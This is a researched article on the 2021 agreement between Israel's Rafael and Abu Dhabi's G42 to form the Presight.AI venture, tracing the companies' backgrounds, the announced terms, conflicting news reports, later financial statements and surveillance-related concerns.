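# The 2021 agreement between Rafael and G42 to form an artificial intelligence joint venture

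## Rafael, G42 and the opening between Israel and the UAE

On 19 April 2021, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, a state-owned Israeli arms maker, and Group 42 (G42), an artificial intelligence (AI) company from Abu Dhabi, announced an agreement to form a joint venture called Presight.AI. It was to sell AI and big data products to banks, hospitals and public safety bodies. Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had agreed to open official relations only eight months earlier.

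Both companies had close ties to their governments. The Israeli state owns Rafael, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. These ties matter as much as what the companies said they would sell, because software that finds patterns in large bodies of data is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Most public information about the deal comes from the companies' press statements or news stories that repeat them. These sources are good evidence of what the companies signed and promised, but not of what they did afterwards.

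### Rafael

Rafael began as the Science Corps, a weapons laboratory that the Israeli government set up in 1948 to do research and design for the army, according to *Rafael Advanced Defense Systems*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. In 1958 the government reorganised the laboratory within the defence ministry and named it Rafael, from the Hebrew for "Armament Development Authority". It became a state-owned limited company in 2002.

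Rafael's main business is missiles and missile defence. It is the main contractor for Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, and makes the interceptors for David's Sling, a longer-range system, with the US company Raytheon. NTI also lists the Popeye family of air-launched cruise missiles, which Rafael has exported to countries including Australia, Turkey, India and South Korea. SIBAT, the Israeli defence ministry's export directorate, describes the company in *Rafael Advanced Defense Systems Ltd* as a supplier of systems "for air, land, sea, space and cyber applications". Rafael also had some experience of civilian markets. In 1993 it founded a technology-transfer business with Elron, an Israeli electronics group, to turn defence technology into products such as medical devices, and one of the resulting firms makes a camera that patients swallow.

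In 2021, the year of the agreement with G42, Rafael had sales of $3.075 billion, a net profit of $133 million and 8,000 employees, according to IsraelDefense's *Rafael concludes FY 2021 with net profit of $133 million* (2022). It had paid the state more than $628 million in dividends since becoming a company. IsraelDefense puts the order backlog at $7.1 billion, but this looks like the previous year's figure, because the results table in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Rafael concludes FY 2021 with a high in sales of $3.1 billion* (2022) lists $9.2 billion for 2021 and $7.1 billion for 2020. Rafael listed a new sea-launched missile, a laser partnership with Lockheed Martin and the sale of an air defence system to the Czech Republic among the year's achievements. It did not list the venture with G42, which suggests that the venture was small compared with the arms business.

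Rafael's sales more than doubled, from 9.9 billion shekels in 2021 to about 21.7 billion in 2025, when 54% went to the Israeli military, according to Ynetnews' *Rafael posts another year of record sales at 21.7 billion shekels*. By the third quarter of 2026 its backlog was 83.1 billion shekels, nearly three times the 2021 level, Zomer (2026) reported in *83 מיליארד שקל* ("83 billion shekels") on the Israeli news site ynet. The state owned Rafael and was its biggest customer, and the defence ministry owed the company 8 billion shekels at that point. Rafael's chief executive, Yoav Turgeman, was still waiting for the government to decide whether to sell shares to the public, and told Zomer that an earlier decision would help the company keep its staff and pay for development. In 2021 the chief executive was Yoav Har-Even, a retired major general.

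### G42

G42, seventy years younger than Rafael, started in 2018 as an AI and cloud computing company with government and private clients, according to *Abu Dhabi's G42 forms AI joint venture with Israel's Rafael*, a Reuters story from the day of the announcement, carried by Israel Hayom. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was also a shareholder. He has been the UAE's national security adviser since 2016 and is a brother of Mohamed bin Zayed, now the country's president. The chief executive, Peng Xiao, had earlier run Pegasus, a data-analysis subsidiary of the Emirati cybersecurity firm DarkMatter, according to Krauss (2020) in the Associated Press story *Israeli, UAE technology firms pen deal on virus research*.

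For G42's first two years, outsiders could not tell who owned it. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42* reported that G42 executives said the company was privately owned but declined to name the owners. In November 2020 Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, became a minority shareholder. As part of the deal, Mubadala handed over two of its technology companies: Injazat, a cloud and cybersecurity business, and Khazna, which runs data centres. It did not disclose the size of its stake.

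On 14 April 2021, five days before the agreement with Rafael, Silver Lake (2021), a US private equity firm that invests in technology, announced a "substantial investment" in G42 but did not disclose the terms. Zawya reported that the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times put the sum at about $800 million. Silver Lake's co-chief executive, Egon Durban, joined a board that already included Sheikh Tahnoun, Peng Xiao, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department and the head of Mubadala. Three of these five directors held senior posts in the government or a state fund. Describing G42 as "privately owned" therefore understated its ties to the state, although no public document showed exactly how its shares were divided.

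By then, G42 had become known for its work in health. During the Covid-19 pandemic it led late-stage trials in the UAE of a vaccine from the Chinese state company Sinopharm, and G42 said in September 2020 that more than 15,000 volunteers had taken part. It also said that it had set up a high-volume testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi in 14 days. Its supercomputer, Artemis, then ranked 31st in the world, was used in a project by the emirate's health department to sequence the genomes of the whole population, according to G42. The company was also building businesses in cloud computing and in government data and services. In January 2020 it had announced the purchase of Bayanat, a mapping and geospatial data company, and it was selling analytics for finance, energy and "smart cities", which use sensors and data to run urban services. G42 thus already claimed a presence in two of the markets that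 Presight.AI was to serve, banking and healthcare. These descriptions are the company's own, and it gave no revenue figures with them.

By 2026 G42 was a far larger group and one of the main builders of AI infrastructure in the Gulf. It had some 25,000 employees in 2024. Its subsidiaries include Core42 (cloud services), Khazna (data centres), Space42 (satellites and mapping), M42 (healthcare) and Presight AI Holding (analytics). Presight AI Holding is listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, and its name is easy to confuse with the joint venture's. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and placed its president, Brad Smith, on the board. A year later G42 announced Stargate UAE, a very large computing site in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. American officials had worried for years about G42's Chinese links, but in July 2026 the US government began to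 let eligible exporters ship certain advanced AI chips to the company without a separate licence for each sale.

### The memoranda of July 2020

Rafael and G42 were in business contact before their governments had official relations. On 2 July 2020, G42 announced two memoranda of understanding, one with Rafael and one with Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), another large state-owned arms maker (G42, 2020). In signing such a memorandum, parties state that they intend to explore working together, usually without binding duties. Executives in the two countries signed by video link.

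The signing came at a delicate time. Egypt and Jordan were the only Arab countries that had made peace with Israel. Krauss reported that the UAE had warned Israel only weeks earlier not to annex West Bank territory as planned, because annexation would wreck Israel's improving relations with the Arab world. But Emirati officials had also suggested that the two countries could set political disputes aside for humanitarian and other projects, and pandemic research fitted that description well. A week before the signing, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had announced an agreement with the UAE without giving details. The UAE's state news agency reported the memoranda, so the Emirati government was evidently willing to make them public.

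These signatures came six weeks before normalisation was announced, so the diplomatic agreement did not create the link between Rafael and G42. Normalisation did make it easier for them to move from a statement of intent to a company with an office and staff in Israel.

The memorandum with Rafael was vague. *Rafael and Group 42 join forces to defeat Covid-19* (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2020) reprinted Rafael's statement, which said the companies would "explore collaborations in the research and development of effective solutions" to the virus. They named no project, budget or deadline. Ariel Karo, Rafael's head of marketing, offered the company's "range of capabilities and knowhow", particularly in AI. The statement also mentions several pandemic devices that Rafael had already developed without G42, including hospital robots, sensors that take body temperature from a distance and a splitter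 that lets two patients share a ventilator.

IAI had a more specific plan. Its radar and sensor subsidiary, Elta, wanted to combine its imaging technology with G42's research on signs of disease in blood. Elta's chief technology officer, Israel Lupa, explained in JNS's *Israeli defense companies team up with UAE firm* that the aim was a device for airports and shopping centre entrances that could scan a person's blood through the skin and flag an infection in seconds. The article also says that Rafael signed both memoranda, which seems to be a misreading of its statement. Elta's chief executive at the time, Yoav Turgeman, has the same name as the man who runs Rafael in 2026.

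No product of Rafael's July 2020 memorandum with G42 appears in the places where one might expect to find it. *The UAE and Israel* (2021) and *The UAE and Israel* (2023), the UAE Embassy in Washington's lists of joint Emirati-Israeli achievements, both include the joint venture and a Covid-19 breath test that G42's healthcare arm agreed to develop with the Israeli start-up NanoScent. Neither includes a Covid-19 product from Rafael and G42. The lists cover only what followed normalisation, so the absence of the memorandum itself means little, but the embassy would have had good reason to include a working device that came out later. Rafael and G42 did not mention the memorandum in their joint statement of April 2021 either. The companies may still have done unpublished research or built a prototype that never reached a customer. The memorandum probably mattered as an introduction between the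 companies, and its medical side probably produced little.

### From normalisation to the joint venture

Israel and the UAE announced on 13 August 2020 that they would normalise relations, according to The Algemeiner's *Top UAE Tech Company to Establish Subsidiary in Israel*. G42 announced the NanoScent partnership on 19 August, and on 10 September it said it was setting up a wholly owned subsidiary in Israel, the first office of any UAE company there. G42 wanted access to Israeli engineers and technology, and in return offered Israeli firms a way into the Emirati market. The office was to work on healthcare and Covid-19 diagnostics, AI research, farming and water technology, smart cities and renewable energy.

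The formal signing of the Abraham Accords came five days later, on 15 September, at a ceremony in Washington where the UAE's foreign minister led the Emirati delegation, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi tech firm Group 42 to open office in Israel*. Under these 2020 agreements, the UAE, Bahrain and later other states normalised relations with Israel. G42 and Silver Lake later dated the Israeli office to the period "following the signing of the Abraham Accords". The office may well have opened then, but the decision to open it was public before the ceremony. By April 2021 the office had a chief executive, Maoz Ben Ari, whom Aviation & Defence Universe (2021) lists among the guests at the signing with Rafael.

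Openly military co-operation began on 11 March 2021, when IAI and Edge, an Emirati defence group, announced a memorandum of understanding to develop a system to stop drones with jammers, guns and missiles, among other means. Janes' *IAI, Edge announce first Israeli-Emirati defence co-operation* called it the first collaboration between the two countries' defence companies since normalisation. That month the UAE's first ambassador to Israel, Mohamed Al Khaja, presented his credentials to the Israeli president.

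Al Khaja attended when Rafael and G42 presented their agreement in Herzliya, near Tel Aviv, a few weeks later. IAI had gone from a Covid-19 memorandum with G42 to a weapons project with a different Emirati partner. Rafael, whose business was also military, stayed with G42 and announced a civilian joint venture, which still needed approval from the Israeli and Emirati authorities.

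## What the companies announced in April 2021

Rafael and G42 announced the deal in a joint press statement, which several outlets reprinted. HSToday, a US homeland security website, has the fullest copy, and Aviation & Defence Universe printed the same paragraphs. FORCE's *Rafael and Group 42 Form New JV for Commercial AI*, from an Indian defence magazine, leaves out only the company profiles at the end. Most other outlets shortened or reworded the text, so the many reports amount to little more than one source. Rafael's law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), added a few details in a notice advertising its work on the deal.

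All of these are statements of intent by parties with an interest in the deal, so the least flattering ones are the most believable. For example, the companies had nothing to gain from saying that regulators could still stop the venture, so that condition is probably accurate. Their predictions of success deserve much less weight.

### The terms

The companies had signed "an agreement to form a new Joint Venture" called Presight.AI. It would pool the partners' knowledge, staff, technology and other resources to "commercialize" AI and big data technologies. The companies expected it to conceive, develop and deploy products "in various programs in the region and globally".

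The companies signed the agreement in Herzliya. A photograph supplied by Rafael, in Israel Defense's *Rafael, UAE's Group 42 form joint venture for development of AI*, shows the two chief executives, Yoav Har-Even and Peng Xiao, signing it. The published guest list also includes the Emirati ambassador, Mohamed Al Khaja; the head of G42's Israeli office, Maoz Ben Ari; and "other dignitaries". Al Khaja was the only government official the companies named.

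Another guest was Sean Teo, whom the companies introduced as the chief executive of Presight.AI. They did not describe Teo's background or say which partner had made the appointment. Still, choosing a chief executive is one of the few signs that the partners had planned beyond the ceremony. Their Covid-19 memorandum of July 2020, by contrast, had not named a project.

The press statement announced that Presight.AI would have a research and development centre in Israel, "tapping into the local talent", but did not specify where the venture would be incorporated. According to BCLP's notice, which appeared as Israel Desks' *Israel’s Rafael Advanced Defense Systems signs new joint venture agreement*, the venture "will have a local company in the UAE" and "plans to have" a research site in Israel. Two of the firm's Dubai lawyers, Greg Nixon and Chizoba Edozie, handled the work, which is consistent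 with a deal centred on an Emirati company. BCLP did not give that company's registered name or say which of the UAE's several company registers it would appear in. Either detail would have made the venture much easier to trace. The firm's later round-up of its Israeli work, BCLP (2022), lists Rafael among the clients behind its 2021 highlights. This supports the claim that BCLP advised Rafael that year, but does not show that the venture opened for business.

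The companies listed the sectors as banking, healthcare, public safety "and others". They did not describe a product for any of them, such as software to spot bank fraud or predict hospital admissions. Seth Frantzman, a Jerusalem Post correspondent, suggested in Middle East Forum's *Israel and UAE Defense Companies Partner on Artificial Intelligence* that the venture could help to fight future pandemics. The companies had not announced this use, but it was a reasonable guess given how they had met.

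Peng Xiao spoke of customers "in Israel, the UAE and internationally". A line above Aviation & Defence Universe's copy of the statement says the Israeli centre would "serve global clients", so the partners wanted to sell beyond Israel and the UAE, though they named no third country.

The agreement was "subject to regulatory approvals by Israeli and UAE authorities". The companies did not identify the authorities or say how long approval might take.

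### What each partner was to contribute

In the statement, the companies made a general promise to pool resources and each described itself in a paragraph, but they didn't list what each would contribute. *Rafael sets up joint AI venture with UAE's G42*, in the Israeli business daily Globes, turned those descriptions into a division of labour, in which Rafael would bring expertise in AI, big data, cybersecurity, intelligence gathering, image processing and space technology. G42 would bring its own AI expertise and its cloud computing, the large banks of rented-out computers on which such software runs.

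Globes's reading is sensible and probably close to what the partners had in mind. Rafael had spent years building tools to sift intelligence data, and G42 had computing power, government clients and recent experience in health. But Globes went further than the companies, describing G42's cloud as already the biggest and strongest when they had written that it was "set to become the largest in the region". Rafael mentioned one of its AI products, Wisdom Stone, but did not explain what it does or promise it to Presight.AI. Outsiders could not tell whether Rafael would hand over working software, license it, lend some engineers or start from scratch.

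Rafael's paragraph also stayed close to the company's usual sales language. It credited Rafael's AI with helping "organizations and governments to achieve and maintain technological superiority" and with assisting decisions "at the national level", which is an odd way to appeal to hospitals or high-street banks. The paragraph may be Rafael's standard company description, so it is weak evidence of hidden plans for the venture, but it does show where Rafael's experience lay.

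### What the speakers said the deal was for

Ambassador Al Khaja saw the deal mainly as a matter of diplomacy, calling it "not just two companies coming together" but a strategic collaboration that would strengthen relations between Israel and the UAE. Al Khaja credited the Abraham Accords with opening trade and investment in several sectors and hoped more agreements would follow.

Har-Even also began with diplomacy, describing the deal as "another leap in the relationship between our countries". He then said that Rafael's long investment in AI, "both for defense and commercial applications", had made the company a global authority, and that working with G42 would take their joint expertise further. He ended by saying that Rafael would look for similar partnerships around the world.

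Peng Xiao, the head of G42, talked most about business. He wanted to develop new technology with Rafael and sell it to "a wide range of commercial sectors", and said the venture was "destined to become a global force of innovation".

BCLP's Jonathan Morris, who managed the firm's relationship with Rafael, added that such a deal had been "virtually unimaginable less than a year ago". This was a slight exaggeration, given the memorandum of July 2020, though a jointly owned company was a much bigger step.

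Presight.AI would need engineers, products and buyers to succeed commercially. But having an Emirati ambassador stand beside the head of an Israeli arms maker helped both governments diplomatically that same day, whether or not the company ever sold anything. Al Khaja's praise is therefore good evidence that the Emirati government wanted people to notice the deal, but not that anyone had tested the business plan.

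### What the companies left out

MergerLinks' *G42 and Rafael to form Presight.AI* (2021), an entry in a database of corporate deals, notes that the partners did not disclose financial terms. They also left out most of the other facts that an investor or a regulator would want. The public did not learn:

- how the partners would divide the shares, and so which of them, if either, would control the venture
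- how much money each would put in
- who would own the software that Presight.AI developed, and what would happen to either partner's technology if they later separated
- how many people would work at the Israeli centre, or where it would be
- when the venture would start work or release a product
- whether any bank, hospital or public body had agreed to buy something.

Some of this secrecy was ordinary, because neither company had public shareholders to inform and G42 had been just as quiet about its deals with its own investors. The missing information on ownership and money is therefore weak evidence of how serious the partners were.

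The announcement named no customer. Companies usually mention a first client when they have one, so Presight.AI probably had none in April 2021. A police force or security agency might have asked the companies not to publicise a contract, but nothing in the announcement indicates that there was one.

According to Har-Even, Rafael had developed its AI for military as well as commercial use. If Presight.AI built on that work, the software ownership terms would help determine how much of it an Emirati partner could keep, change or resell.

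### Where the first reports differ

The smallest disagreement is over the date of the signing. On Monday 19 April, Globes wrote that the companies had signed "yesterday", which would be Sunday the 18th, but a photo caption in Frantzman's article dates the ceremony to the 19th. The companies wrote only that they "announced today the signing of an agreement", which fits either date, and Sunday was then a normal working day in both countries. Aviation & Defence Universe's copy is datelined 20 April, but Israel Defense and Bloomberg's *UAE’s G42 sets up data JV with Israel’s Rafael* (2021) both place the announcement on the Monday. The announcement was therefore made on the 19th, while the signing could have happened that day or the day before.

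More importantly, the reports differ on whether the venture was civilian. Globes described it as a joint venture "in the civilian sector". *Best-in-Class Solutions for Banking, Healthcare, Public Safety and Others*, from the defence trade publisher Mönch, says the venture would sell to "multiple sectors, including defence". The rest of that article follows the press statement closely, and its headline and second paragraph list the usual three sectors without defence. Mönch cited no interview or document for the extra words. The most likely explanation is that an editor who writes about arms companies added them, perhaps because Har-Even had mentioned Rafael's defence work.

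Globes is closer to the statement. All three named sectors are civilian, and Peng Xiao spoke of "commercial sectors". Har-Even used "commercial" as the opposite of "defense", which suggests that Peng Xiao meant non-military sectors. The word "commercialize" does not by itself imply civilian products, because companies also commercialize weapons.

The venture is best described as one for civilian markets, though Rafael and G42 made no public promise to stay in them. The word "civilian" came from Globes, and the companies left the list of sectors open and did not rule out military customers. Public safety is the least clearly civilian of the three sectors, since police and security agencies can use the same software for surveillance. Bloomberg expected co-operation on data to "likely deepen" relations between Israel and the UAE "into the security sphere", but it based that judgement on who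 the partners were, not on any term of the agreement.

The third difference is whether the venture existed yet. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi's G42 forms big data JV with Israeli defence company Rafael* (2021) opened by reporting that G42 "has formed a joint venture", although its last line added that the agreement still needed approval from both countries. Ynetnews' *Israel's Rafael, UAE's Group 42 set up AI-focused joint venture* used nearly the same text, so it is not independent confirmation. Bloomberg wrote in one sentence that G42 "has set up a venture" and in the next that it had signed an agreement to form one.

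The companies' statement supports "agreed to form" but not "formed", because approvals were still outstanding and the companies described every practical step in the future tense, saying that Presight.AI "will combine" resources and "will establish" a research centre. The headlines in FORCE and Israel Defense were ambiguous because both used "form", which in the present tense can describe a plan or a finished act. Speakers at the ceremony also talked about "the new JV" as if it already existed, and it already had a chief executive. A lawyer might add that a signed contract creates a partnership of a sort before anyone registers a company. MergerLinks used the more careful wording "set to form" and listed the deal as "Announced". The entry still had that status on a page with a 2025 copyright notice, though possibly only because nobody had updated it.

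The looser wording soon spread to official documents. On a list dated 3 September 2021, the UAE Embassy in Washington wrote that G42 and Rafael "formed a joint venture" in April. The embassy probably copied the phrase from the news, since the companies were still waiting for approval in April. It might instead have known that the venture had gone ahead by September, because elsewhere in the list it carefully separated memoranda from firmer agreements and even noted that one gas deal was non-binding.

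## What accounts and later records show became of the venture

A company called Presight did go into business in Abu Dhabi, but its accounts show no sign of Rafael. The best evidence is *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the years ended 31 December 2022*, the first accounts of Presight AI Holding, the G42 subsidiary incorporated on 12 December 2022. The notes do not mention Rafael or Israel. Deloitte audited the accounts and gave a clean opinion in February 2023, so they are firmer evidence than a press statement. However, they cover only one part of G42 and were not meant to explain what had happened to an earlier announcement.

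### The company with nearly the same name

The subsidiaries in the accounts include Presight AI Ltd, an Abu Dhabi company whose activities include data processing, computer consultancy and "business incubator". BCLP had written that the joint venture would have a local company in the UAE, and Presight AI Ltd may have been intended as that company. Presight AI Holding reported owning 100% of Presight AI Ltd at the end of both 2021 and 2022. If Presight AI Ltd was meant to be the joint venture, Rafael owned none of it eight months after the signing.

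The 2021 ownership figure needs some caution because the holding company did not exist then. G42 transferred the subsidiaries to it in December 2022 for a nominal sum, and the accountants presented them as if they had always been one group. The 2021 ownership column was therefore written more than a year after the date it refers to.

At least one percentage in the same table also seems to be wrong. The table lists the group's stake in Intellibrain at the end of 2022 as 99%, but another note in the same accounts lists an outside investor with 40%. Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2023* changed the group's stake at the end of 2022 to 60% but kept the 100% for Presight AI Ltd, so the 100% is probably right.

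### How a Rafael stake would appear

How G42 would account for Presight.AI depended on who controlled the venture. If G42 had kept control, its group accounts would have included all of the venture's revenue and costs, and shown Rafael's share of the profit and net assets separately as a non-controlling interest. If the partners had shared control, so that major decisions needed the consent of both, the group accounts would have left out the venture's revenue and costs. They would have shown G42's holding as a single asset and its share of the profit as a single line.

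The accounts show no sign of shared control. The income statement has no line for profit from a joint venture, and there is no accounting policy for one. The group's only investment spending in 2021 and 2022 was about $2.7 million on equipment and software, so it put no cash into a joint venture. It could still have contributed staff or existing software, which might not appear in the cash figures.

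The accounts do show one outside investor, which owned 40% of two small companies, JTO Holding SPV and Intellibrain. Together the companies made a profit of $79,996,000 in 2022. The group reported 40% of that, $31,998,000, as the non-controlling interest, and the other $47,998,000 belonged to Presight AI Holding. If Rafael had owned 40% of Presight AI Ltd, with G42 in control, the group would have divided that company's profit in the same way.

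Presight did not name the investor. The contract behind the stake dates from 20 October 2020, six months before the ceremony in Herzliya, so it is not the agreement that Rafael and G42 announced there. Under the contract, the investor was to contribute intellectual property, and in April 2022 it assigned the rights to JTO without payment. The two companies had revenue of $80 million that year but costs of only $4,000, too little to run a research centre. In 2023 the investor's share of profit fell to 494,000 dirhams, about $135,000.

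In the same case, the investor already held its 40% in 2021, but the non-controlling interest that year was zero because the companies had not started operating. A Rafael stake in a dormant company would also have produced a zero, so this test would miss it. The ownership table is therefore better evidence against a Rafael stake than the missing profit is.

### A business from inside G42

Presight AI Holding did not originate in the venture with Rafael. By 1 January 2021, more than three months before the signing, the companies that G42 put into it had built up $110 million in retained profits. The same day, they took over a set of working projects with net assets of $114.9 million from another G42 company.

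In 2021, $362.6 million of their $363.2 million revenue came from related parties, meaning organisations connected to the group through ownership or management. The group described its customers as mainly government entities, whereas Presight.AI was to serve banks and hospitals. About a fifth of the 2022 revenue came from outside the UAE, but Presight did not break it down by country, so the accounts do not show whether any of it came from Israel.

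The accounts also cover the first weeks of 2023, when the group completed the legal transfer of its subsidiaries, changed its banking arrangements, declared dividends and issued shares ahead of a public offering. It did not report a partner joining or leaving.

Presight AI Holding listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange on 27 March 2023 and raised about $496 million. The 2023 accounts show 2.24 billion dirhams of new share capital, of which about 425 million came from shares issued before the offering. The rest, roughly $494 million, is consistent with the amount raised, and fees could explain the small gap.

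In their report for 2023, Presight's directors described the group as "Founded in 2022". This omits the agreement with Rafael, but it also omits the group's own earlier business, so the date is probably just when G42 incorporated the holding company. The group's subsidiaries at the end of 2023 were all in the UAE or Kazakhstan. Presight mentioned a new branch in Azerbaijan that had not yet begun work, so it would probably have mentioned a research centre in Israel if it had owned one.

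G42 could still have kept a venture with Rafael elsewhere in the group. Its parent company is private, and a venture held there would not appear in these accounts. Staffing does not show whether a venture existed either, because another G42 company legally employed Presight AI Holding's workers and charged it for them. Engineers in Israel could have worked on Presight products from G42's own office.

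Since its listing, Presight AI Holding has named the partners in several other joint ventures:

- In June 2024 it agreed to take 51% of AIQ, an energy AI company, with the Abu Dhabi state oil company ADNOC keeping 49%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Presight AI Holding plc Partners with ADNOC and G42* (2024).
- It formed a venture for financial technology with the UAE's central bank, CBUAE.
- It has another with Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, according to a June 2026 profile in Business Today.

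The company therefore normally publicizes a partnership when it wants to advertise the partner. It may not have wanted to advertise an Israeli arms maker, particularly during a war, so its silence about Rafael is only moderate evidence that the two never shared a business. The central bank venture shows that Presight AI Holding found another way into finance, one of the sectors Presight.AI was meant to serve.

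### The executives and the Israeli offices

The Jewish Press (2021) and other outlets listed Sean Teo of Presight.AI and Maoz Ben Ari of G42's Israeli office among the guests at the signing. Their later careers might have shown whether the venture opened, but no later report about either man's work has come to light. Thomas Pramotedham, who had earlier held senior posts at G42, was chief executive of Presight AI Holding in June 2026. Teo was not among that company's five directors at the end of 2023. Presight AI Holding was a different company from the joint venture, so his absence from its board does not show that he left the venture or that the venture closed.

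There is even less evidence of the research centre. The partners promised it in April 2021, but no address, opening or job advertisement for it has surfaced. It also overlapped with G42's existing office in Israel, where G42 had planned for experts from both countries to lead AI research and other work. G42 could have hired Israeli engineers there without sharing the results with Rafael.

It is also unclear what became of the office, but G42 was still doing business with Israelis more than two years after the signing. According to Zawya, G42 and Viola, an Israeli technology investment group, launched a joint venture called Global Valley to supply clients with technology staff and ready-made research centres. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, dates the launch to 18 June 2023. G42 is therefore unlikely to have retreated generally from Israel before then.

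News coverage of Presight.AI, in Globes and elsewhere, seems to stop in 2021. The only later official sign that the venture might have survived is its place on the UAE Embassy in Washington's 2023 list of joint achievements, but embassy staff may have carried the entry over from the 2021 list. No announcement that the partners cancelled the venture has been found. The evidence shows at most that it left no public trace of activity, because a company can sit dormant for years or work for clients who want no publicity.

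Other records could show what became of the venture. The registration file of Presight AI Ltd should show when G42 set it up and whether Rafael ever held shares in it. Israel's company register would include any Israeli subsidiary, and the prospectus for the 2023 listing should describe how the group was formed. Rafael's financial reports might list the venture as an investment.

### The approvals Rafael needed

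The agreement depended on approval from both governments. As a state-owned company, Rafael needs the Israeli government's approval to found another company or buy into one, under the Government Companies Law of 1975. It is also subject to export controls. Under the Defense Export Control Law of 2007, an Israeli company needs a defence ministry licence to export military equipment or know-how, and a separate one to market it. Other rules cover dual-use technology.

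These rules could have applied to Presight.AI even if all its customers were civilian, because Rafael had developed its AI partly for military use. Rafael might have needed a licence before its engineers could share software built on that work with colleagues in Abu Dhabi. Approval to form the company would not have included permission to share the software, so the venture could have been legally formed without receiving the technology that made Rafael a useful partner.

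No report that either government approved or refused the venture has come to light.

A newer Rafael deal had similar conditions. On 2 December 2026, Rafael and the Moroccan company Al Nasr Industries & Systems announced a joint venture to make weapons in Morocco for its army and for export. Authorities in both countries still had to approve it, and the partners did not disclose their stakes or investment, according to IsraelInfo's *Израильский концерн «Рафаэль» создает в Марокко совместное предприятие по производству оружия* ("Israeli company Rafael creates a weapons joint venture in Morocco"). That headline presents the venture as already under way, while Le 360's *Maroc-Israël. Et de trois* describes only an intention to create one. Reports on the G42 agreement in 2021 also blurred the difference between a planned venture and one already under way.

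In other respects the Moroccan plan is much more definite. It has an intended buyer, the Moroccan army, which has bought Rafael weapons since 2021. Rafael is to train local engineers and technicians, and the venture will order parts from Moroccan suppliers. allAfrica's *Trois géants israéliens de l'armement apportent leur soutien aux ambitions du pays* (2026) reported that IAI and Elbit, another large Israeli arms maker, also announced partnerships with Al Nasr that week. Elbit and Al Nasr disclosed a 50–50 split, so Rafael's secrecy about its own stake was a choice rather than an industry rule. Morocco's venture may still fail, but the comparison suggests that the lack of a customer was the worrying omission in 2021, rather than the lack of ownership figures.

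### Why the venture left no trace

The best-supported explanation is that G42 decided to build the Presight business alone. It owned all of Presight AI Ltd, put its own projects into the holding company and sold shares in that company under nearly the same name as the joint venture. The evidence for these actions is firm, but it does not establish G42's motive. G42 may have dropped Rafael to keep the business for itself, or it may have reused a good name after the venture had already failed. If it did drop Rafael, it was probably not because it wanted to leave Israel, given the later deal with Viola. US pressure on G42 concerned its links with China, and no evidence connects that pressure to the end of an Israeli partnership.

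A refusal or long delay by regulators is also plausible but unsupported, since no decision has been reported. The partners had warned that they needed approval, and officials had good reason to examine a transfer of technology from a state arms maker to a foreign AI company. But the Moroccan deal carries the same condition, so the condition does not suggest that this venture was in special difficulty. Both governments had also publicly welcomed closer business ties, and the Emirati ambassador had attended the ceremony.

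The partners may also have failed to find work for the venture. They had announced no product, budget or first customer, and their Covid-19 memorandum had apparently led to nothing. Such a venture can end without a regulator blocking it or its owners quarrelling. No direct evidence supports this explanation either, but it requires fewer assumptions than the others.

The Gaza war began in October 2023, too late to be the original cause. By then Presight AI Holding had been listed for six months, and its accounts showed no outside owner of Presight AI Ltd from the end of 2021 onward. The war could have ended a venture that still existed elsewhere in G42, or made both partners less willing to talk about it. It also gave Rafael less reason to pursue civilian software, because its arms sales were growing fast. Rafael made a net profit of $423 million in 2025, according to Le 360.

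## Concerns about military and surveillance ties with G42

Academics, rights groups, US politicians and Israeli analysts have written about G42 or the wider security trade between Israel and the UAE, but there is no known published criticism of Rafael's agreement with G42 or of their joint venture, Presight.AI. Rafael has made no known public comment on G42's record.

In MERIP's *The Military Industrial Backbone of Normalization* (2025), Tariq Dana, an academic at the Doha Institute for Graduate Studies, argued that the Abraham Accords brought an old and discreet trade in Israeli surveillance tools into the open. Dana described G42 as "positioned to be a key conduit for Israeli repression technology". This was a prediction, and Dana did not identify any Israeli product that had reached the UAE through G42. Dana also did not mention the agreement with Rafael, which would have been an obvious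 example.

The digital-rights group SMEX made a similar argument in December 2021, eight months after the signing, in *Israel's presence at Expo Dubai 2020 is a threat to digital rights*, published by Global Voices. SMEX warned that Israel's security ties with the UAE threatened the privacy of people there and across the Arabic-speaking region, citing spyware, unmanned ships and the Israeli drones that Dubai's police flew over the Expo site. It did not mention Presight.AI either, although the venture was to sell to public safety bodies.

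### Military AI in a civilian venture

The best evidence that the venture could have drawn on military technology is Har-Even's remark that Rafael had developed its AI for both defense and civilian markets. In the press statement reproduced by HSToday, Rafael also listed Wisdom Stone among its "defense and civilian solutions", presenting its work for the two markets as one body of expertise.

Israel Defense's *Operational Data Fusion* describes a Rafael system called the Philosopher's Stone, which gives military units a shared, real-time intelligence picture even when their equipment uses different data types and protocols. This may be the same system as Wisdom Stone. The Hebrew term for the philosopher's stone literally means "stone of the wise", so the two English names are probably translations of one Hebrew name, though no source confirms this.

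Two other Rafael products have related uses. Imilite helps analysts sort and examine images from aircraft and satellites. Fire Weaver links sensors and weapons on a battlefield, so that when one unit finds a target, the software can propose the best-placed unit to fire at it.

Much of this technology would be useful to police. The method that combines radar tracks with intercepted messages can also combine emergency calls, number plates and criminal records from separate databases. Software that finds a vehicle in drone footage could be retrained on street-level images to find a car, an abandoned bag or a particular person in security camera footage. Police have no equivalent of Fire Weaver's weapon selection, but similar software could choose which patrol car or ambulance to send. Banks and hospitals would have less use for image analysis, though both need to combine records from incompatible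 systems. Rafael and G42 did not announce any of these uses.

Technology could also have moved in the other direction. If engineers at Presight.AI had improved a tool for finding people in crowds, either partner might have wanted to offer it to military or intelligence customers. Whether they could have done so would have depended on the software ownership terms, which were not disclosed.

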